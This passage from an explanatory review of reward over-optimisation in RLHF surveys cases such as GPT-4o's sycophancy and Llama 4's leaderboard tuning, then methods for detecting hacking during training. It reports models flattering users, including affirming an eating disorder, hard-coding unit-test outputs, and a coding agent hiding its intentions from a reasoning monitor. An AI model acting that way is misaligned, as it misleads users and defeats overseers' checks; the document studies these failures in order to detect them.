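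Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy, which none of the tests required for release measured. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

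OpenAI's account is strong evidence of how the model behaved, what changed in training and why the model was released, but weaker evidence of what caused the behaviour. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It gives no results from training runs that left out one change at a time.

Outside accounts give more examples of the sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations and received lines celebrating hunger. Lambert describes a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" and was told that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert uses the case to illustrate how RLHF can promote sycophancy, and suggests that preference data can reinforce it when supportive replies are rated above accurate ones. This reading of OpenAI's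 account is plausible, but the replies alone cannot confirm it.

The problem appears to have come mainly from what users rewarded, since the A/B test suggested that they liked the model. Predicting their ratings accurately would not have prevented it. Whether this was over-optimisation in the strict sense is less certain, because OpenAI has not published a curve showing approval rising during training while quality fell. It had also changed the mixture of rewards, so the new mixture may have been worse from the start.

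### Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two models and vote for one. The votes are converted into scores on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons. Developers advertise high rankings, which gives them a reason to train models for voters' preferences.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its launch announcement, quoted in the software developer Willison's *Llama 4*, reported an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Meta had released a different version for download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, arranged to test the released model and changed its rules.

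The released version did much worse, ranking below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News. A social-media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, which the published comparisons suggest voters had liked.

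Meta confirmed that the experimental version was "chat optimized". Some commentators called this cheating, although heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta did not say in its statements how it trained the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it used a reward model or data from the Arena.

The case is good evidence that tuning a model for chat can greatly improve its leaderboard position, but it does not show that the answers got worse. Voters preferred them, so any error lay in what voters rewarded, and some voters may have found the longer, formatted answers more useful. Settling this would require comparing both versions on other tasks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also describes systematic problems with the leaderboard itself, which may have built up through successive design choices and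 concessions to large providers.

### Developers' reports from 2026

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested each new version on randomly assigned users for a week. The tests measured how regularly users engaged (breadth) and how much they engaged if they did so at all (depth).

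The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with a typical 50% to 65% for successful versions. But version 12's win rate on internal traffic dropped to 43.7%. In live engagement, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised them by 4.47% and 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the policy to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably. Their accuracy tests show that reward models became outdated quickly. One trained on data up to November 2024 correctly ranked only 54.6% of pairs from the next batch of interactive chats, barely better than chance. A reward model whose training data included that batch reached 66.9%. In a separate live test, policies trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations had 10.6% more depth than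 policies trained on older prompts.

The explanation is plausible, but annotators might also have preferred version 12. The reward model learned mainly from their choices of the more engaging answer in each pair. If they would have preferred version 12, the mismatch was between annotators and users, not between annotators and the reward model. A human comparison of versions 11 and 12 would help to settle this. Emoji use rose sharply in version 12, but it had also risen in the successful version 11, so emojis alone are unlikely to explain the setback.

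Nie and colleagues now aim to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%. The next three versions stayed within that limit and engagement grew again, but a single failure is little evidence for where the limit should be or how common such failures are. Even if every release carried the same risk, one failure in eight releases is compatible with an underlying failure rate from 0.3% to 53%. Engagement is also only a proxy for what is good for users, so a version could harm them and still count as a success.

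The second case from 2026 is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, which traces a growing tendency in its models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

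OpenAI staff compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher. This is direct evidence of an error in the reward signal, since OpenAI wanted a playful style, not these particular words. OpenAI does not report that the answers became less useful, so the result is not evidence of over-optimisation in the full sense.

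The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, where it had been rewarded. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI suggests that supervised fine-tuning on the models' own outputs reinforced the habit, and it found many examples containing these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never included the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the mentions in Codex, its coding agent.

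## How over-optimisation is detected during training

Developers cannot measure the true reward during a real training run, and the proxy reward usually rises whether the answers are getting better or worse. They therefore rely on substitutes, such as a second judge, statistics about the policy's answers, or patterns inside the networks. Each of these can miss a decline in quality, and several also raise false alarms.

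### A second judge

The most direct check is to score the policy's answers with a judge that is not used in training. At regular intervals, developers save a copy of the policy (a checkpoint), sample its answers to held-out prompts and score them with this judge. If the judge's scores fall while the proxy reward keeps rising, the policy is probably over-optimised.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their existing preference comparisons in half and built a reward model from each half. They trained policies against the "train" reward model and scored them with the "test" reward model. This is the split-data experiment that Lambert describes. In one set of runs, policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another,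 each policy trained against a reward model of its own size.

In every run the two scores agreed closely at first and then separated, with the test score lower. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. A gap between the scores shows only that the train model's score for the policy is too high. The policy has passed its peak, as measured by the test model, when the test score starts to fall.

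The split can reveal only some errors. Write each score as the sum of the true reward V, an error S that both models share, and an error of the model's own:

train score = V + S + E₁

test score = V + S + E₂

Training favours answers that the training reward model overrates. Where the test reward model's errors are independent of the training model's, the test score does not rise with this overrating, so comparing the two scores exposes it. But errors that the two models share raise both scores. If the true quality of the answers falls by 1 point while the shared error rises by 1.5, the test score goes up by half a point although the answers have got worse. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same way.

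A second judge should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models with different pretraining exposed about twice as much exaggeration as reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Training the second judge on different labels would also help. Using a public reward model as the second judge avoids splitting the preference data in half, but many public models share a base model or training data. In DPO, the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs can't replace a second judge, because it hardly tracked the win rate.

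Bai and colleagues regard human comparison as the more rigorous test. Crowdworkers compare answers from checkpoints saved throughout training, including the first, and their choices determine each checkpoint's Elo score. Testing every checkpoint this way is slow and expensive, but testing two or three is affordable. About 400 comparisons can distinguish a 55% preference from an even split, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. At AlpacaFarm's price of roughly $0.30 each, they would cost about $120. People can still approve of bad answers, or notice a problem without identifying it, as some expert testers did before the GPT-4o update.

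### Distributions of scores

An average score can hide a problem that affects only some answers. Bai and colleagues found such a problem by comparing the policy's scores with those in the reward model's training data, separately for two kinds of prompt. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the policy scored near the top of the range in the data, where the reward model had few training examples. On ordinary requests for help, it scored well within that range.

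They concluded that the policy was over-optimised for harmlessness and probably under-optimised for helpfulness. Its behaviour fitted this explanation, as did that of many earlier policies, which had recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would have obscured the difference. This check needs no second judge, but it shows only that the reward model has too little data at those scores, not that the scores are wrong.

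Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores in their four-round simulation. Every 300 training steps, the policy answered 2,000 held-out instructions and both reward models scored the answers. They rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because changing the zero point or unit of a reward model's scores doesn't change how it ranks policies. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

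MMD starts from a function called a kernel, k(a, b), which is 1 when two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. Wolf and colleagues used the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/(2w²)), where w sets how quickly it falls. If p and p′ are proxy scores of two different answers, and g and g′ are gold scores, then

MMD² = average of k(p, p′) + average of k(g, g′) − 2 · average of k(p, g).

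The result is zero if the two distributions are the same, apart from sampling noise, and grows as they diverge.

Suppose the proxy gives half of the answers a score of 1 and the other half −1, while the gold model gives 80% of them 0.5 and the remaining 20% a very low score of −2. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so comparing their averages shows no difference. MMD² does detect the difference, since with w = 1 it is 0.568 + 0.694 − 2 × 0.545, or about 0.17.

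In every round of the simulation, MMD fell and then rose again at high KL divergence, with the steepest rise in the first. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together from round to round and showed this mismatch much less clearly. Very high scores strongly influence training, so a disagreement about a small group of answers can matter more than its effect on the average suggests.

MMD has a serious weakness, however, because it ignores which answer received which score. Suppose one judge gives half the answers 1 and the rest −1, and a second judge gives every answer the opposite score. The judges disagree about every answer, but MMD is zero because the two distributions are identical. Developers can detect this disagreement by calculating the correlation between the two judges' scores. Repeating the rescaling at each checkpoint also removes any difference in average score, so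 developers who do this still need to track the averages.

A low MMD does not identify the best policy either. When Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model on only the newest data, MMD stayed low in the fourth round, but pooling the data from all rounds gave higher gold scores. Outside a simulation there is no gold model, so a second judge has to take its place, and it may share errors with the first.

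### KL divergence, style and unrelated tests

Training software usually reports the KL divergence already. It is a good measure of how far a run has gone, but over-optimisation doesn't begin at the same distance in every run. One small policy in the PPO reproduction by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues had collapsed at about 50 nats, while the gold reward in a run by Ono and colleagues kept rising until about 100 nats.

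Wang and colleagues point out that KL divergence measures the size of a change without regard to its meaning. Suppose a policy raises the share of answers that open with flattery from 5% to 95% and changes nothing else. The divergence is 0.9 × log 19, or about 2.65 nats. Many small changes in wording that don't matter to the reader can add up to a much larger divergence.

A straight line on a plot of proxy reward against the square root of KL divergence does not rule out over-optimisation. Bai and colleagues found a roughly straight line and hoped that such regularities might help to detect unexpected behaviour. But in the simulation by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score also grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence, even after the gold score had begun to fall.

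Answer length is easy to record, and an increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the answers have got worse. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO on a task chosen to expose length bias. The average answer grew from 142 to 341 tokens, or to 261 with a KL penalty. But overlap with the reference summaries also rose slightly, and GPT-4o preferred the PPO policy to the SFT model in 56.2% of comparisons.

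Comparing a policy's raw win rate with its length-controlled win rate can indicate whether longer answers account for some of its gain. In the R2M trials by Huang and colleagues, ordinary RLOO training made a Qwen policy's answers 43% longer. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 6.4 points, and its MT-Bench score did not change. This suggests that some of the apparent gain came from length.

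Developers can also count lists, emojis or repeated opening phrases, although this works only for habits they have thought of. Wang and colleagues describe a more general check, the evaluator stress test. It changes only the formatting in one version of the policy's answers and damages the content in another, then measures how much the reward model's score moves in each case. If adding headings raises the score by 0.8 points but deleting the key fact lowers it by only 0.3, there is reason to doubt that recent gains in reward reflect better answers.

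Automatically graded tests of other skills can reveal damage that preference judges would miss. Dong and colleagues did not choose a policy with higher chat scores, partly because its scores on academic benchmarks had dropped. Even with a sound reward, scores can also drop because the model is forgetting skills that the training prompts did not cover.

Over-optimisation can also occur while scores are stable or rising. Beigi and colleagues set programming tasks in which the policy could see the unit tests and cheat, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. After PPO, Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests in 56.9% of cases, up from 3.8%, but the share of problems it solved on held-out tests also rose, from 31.6% to 37.1%. Monitoring only for a drop in coding ability would have missed the gaming.

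### Signs inside the networks

A reward model reduces everything it computes about an answer to one number. Some researchers look for signs of over-optimisation in the activations that produce this number.

*InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model designed to make over-optimisation easier to detect. It compresses each prompt and answer into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and calculates the score from that vector alone. Training uses an information bottleneck, which rewards vectors that predict the raters' choices and penalises them for carrying any other information about the text. The paper's warning signal, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the policy's answers in the latent space and measures how far the groups deviate from the SFT model's answers. The index jumped when outliers appeared during training.

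Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed a simpler index, the share of answers that are outliers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pass answers from the SFT model and the current policy through the reward model, and record their latent vectors.
2. Calculate the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the SFT model's vectors.
3. For each of the policy's answers, with vector s, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
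4. Flag the answer if an SFT answer would have a distance that large less than 1% of the time, and report the flagged share.

The fourth step assumes that the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution, in which case d² follows a chi-squared distribution.

Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as large if the SFT model's answers vary little in that direction. Suppose the latent vectors have two uncorrelated components, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An answer 2 units from the average along the first component has d² = 1, and 61% of SFT answers would be at least as far out. An answer 2 units away along the second has d² = 16, which only 0.03% would reach, so only this answer is flagged.

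Miao and colleagues tested the idea with four base models and 15 datasets. Answers that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking for being overcautious, off the point or repetitive lay much further from the SFT average than other answers. With an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The policy's win rate also fell later in training.

GPT-4 supplied both the hacking labels and the win rates, so neither would reveal an exploit that GPT-4 also rates highly. The index also measures difference from the SFT model, so a policy that learned a useful new kind of answer could raise it. Miao and colleagues add to the training reward a penalty on the same distance and report that the outlier share then stays low. This confirms that the penalty works as intended, but the low share is no longer independent evidence that the answers are good.

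The method is also unreliable with an ordinary reward model, because outliers in that model's latent space were scattered and did not reliably match hacked answers. A team that trains against a public reward model would therefore have to train a second, bottlenecked model to monitor the run. *InfoRM* recommends using a bottlenecked model this way.

Beigi and colleagues work with the last hidden layer of an ordinary reward model instead. They train one policy, the Hacker, to earn high rewards while escaping detection, and a small classifier, the Auditor, to tell its exploits from good answers. Since some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, they select examples of exploitation with the score

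(1 − C) · G.

G is the Hacker answer's reward minus the preferred answer's reward, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does, with 1 meaning the same direction. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, G is 2. The score is then 0.2 for C = 0.9 and 1.8 for C = 0.1, so an answer with C = 0.1 is a much stronger candidate.

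Using the Auditor to reduce suspicious rewards during training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of sycophancy from 67.6% to 36.4% with almost no loss of helpfulness. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped to suppress others. But the selection rule depends on how the reward model distinguishes good answers from bad ones. If preferred answers are usually longer, padding may move an answer in the direction the reward model associates with good answers and go unflagged.

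Other signals come from the policy's activations. Wang and colleagues describe work in which the activations in the policy's final layer shrank sharply as reward hacking began, a sign that the policy was ignoring the prompt in favour of a template. Measuring this takes almost no extra compute. Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that a policy's hidden states are less similar for two answers with different preference labels than for two with the same label, and that the gap widens in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar hidden states also had closer reward scores.

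These similarities show that the policy's activations carry information about preferences, which is why R2M feeds hidden states to the reward model. Huang and colleagues did not test the similarities as a warning sign of over-optimisation. Ono and colleagues use a measure to find answers whose training signal could easily change sign, but they did not test it as a warning sign either.

Any signal used to detect over-optimisation becomes less trustworthy once training acts on it. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which reading a coding agent's written reasoning exposed more reward hacking than watching its actions alone. In those experiments, the agent learned to hide its intentions once the monitor became part of the training reward. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that penalising shortcuts a model openly discussed in its reasoning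 caused more shortcuts to go unmentioned. Developers who add a monitor to the reward therefore need another check that is not part of the reward.

### Vetting a reward model beforehand

Rejecting a poor reward model before training starts would save compute. The usual test is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends on which pairs are tested. Benchmarks contain answers from many models to general prompts, but during training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts.

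Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, predicts reward models' performance in use. On most of the benchmark, each question has one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection among one SFT model's answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected.

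RewardBench 2 scores were much less informative about PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model against 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similar results. Policies trained with these reward models roughly matched a DPO model trained on the same preference data. The DPO model averaged 60.3 on nine tests, compared with 54.1 for the SFT model.

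Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of fine-tuning, even though both descended from the same Llama base, and when the reward model had been trained on different prompts. Changing the KL coefficient did not remove the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying a good reward model's training recipe instead of downloading its weights. However, Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe improved a GLM policy with a downloaded Qwen-based reward model.

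Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several PPO runs with each reward model, so their results compare only peak performance. Policies trained with two different reward models may reach the same peak but decline at different rates afterwards.

Other studies also find weak relationships between reward-model benchmark scores and downstream results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, both higher than those for the two older benchmarks it examined. But its published rank correlations are all consistent with a comparison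 of only six reward models, and random orderings of six would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, partly because accuracy varied so little between models, from 73% to 76%. A score that also accounted for the soundness of the written reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. Evidently, the models reach some correct verdicts through poor reasoning that does not carry over to new answers.

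Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can produce policies that perform very differently. With Mistral-7B, Miao and colleagues' bottlenecked reward model ranked 73.6% of held-out helpfulness pairs correctly, and an ordinary one ranked 73.7%. When GPT-4 compared the resulting policies on helpfulness prompts, the one trained with the bottlenecked model won 75.5% of the time and lost 8.6%. The other policy got worse late in training, so an earlier checkpoint might have narrowed the gap.

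Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. A reward model that scores a good answer 1.01 and a bad one 1.00 ranks them as accurately as one that scores them 3 and 1, but in methods that do not rescale rewards, the first gives the policy a signal 200 times weaker. Malik and colleagues cite the finding by Razin and colleagues that the outcome of training depends on the spread of scores over a policy's answers to the same prompt, as well as on accuracy.

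A benchmark score is a reasonable way to rule out weak reward models and to choose one for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, developers learn more by having people or a second judge label pairs of answers from their own policy, and then running a short trial. Best-of-n alone is not an adequate trial, because reward models that did well at it did not reliably produce good policies with PPO.

### Choosing where to stop

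In the following invented run, a team saves a checkpoint every 200 steps. A second judge, built on a different base model and trained on different labels, compares each checkpoint's answers with the SFT model's on 1,000 held-out prompts. The proxy reward starts at zero.

| Step | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Second judge's win rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 210 |
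| 200 | 4 | 0.9 | 59% | 225 |
| 400 | 9 | 1.5 | 65% | 240 |
| 600 | 16 | 2.0 | 68% | 260 |
| 800 | 25 | 2.4 | 69% | 330 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 2.9 | 67% | 430 |
| 1,200 | 49 | 3.5 | 62% | 560 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, at about half a point per unit of √KL, and shows no sign of over-optimisation. The second judge's win rate is highest at step 800. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the dip at step 1,000 could be chance. The drop to 62% is too large to be chance, and the team ends the run at step 1,200.

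The choice is now between the checkpoints at steps 600 and 800, whose win rates are too close to tell apart. The average answer grows by 27% from step 600 to step 800, compared with 8% over the previous 200 steps. The second judge may be biased towards long answers, in which case the true peak could be earlier than its scores indicate.

The team therefore pays for 400 human comparisons between the two checkpoints. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the proxy's gain of 0.4 points implies that step 800 should win 60% of them, but it wins 48%. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with equal quality and not with a 60% win rate. Step 600 is the better choice because its answers are about as good and shorter, and it has moved less far from the SFT model.

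A simple rule would have led to the same checkpoint. The rule is to continue training until the second judge's score has clearly fallen, then go back to the earliest checkpoint whose score is within one standard error of the best. This wastes some training, 600 steps in this case, but avoids stopping at a chance dip. The rule is still subject to the second judge's errors, and it would miss a later, higher peak.

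The second judge's scores also become less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose checkpoints. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their measured win rates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest would exceed the true value by 2.8 points on average. Before reporting how good step 600 is, the team should test it on new prompts, preferably with a judge that wasn't used to choose it.
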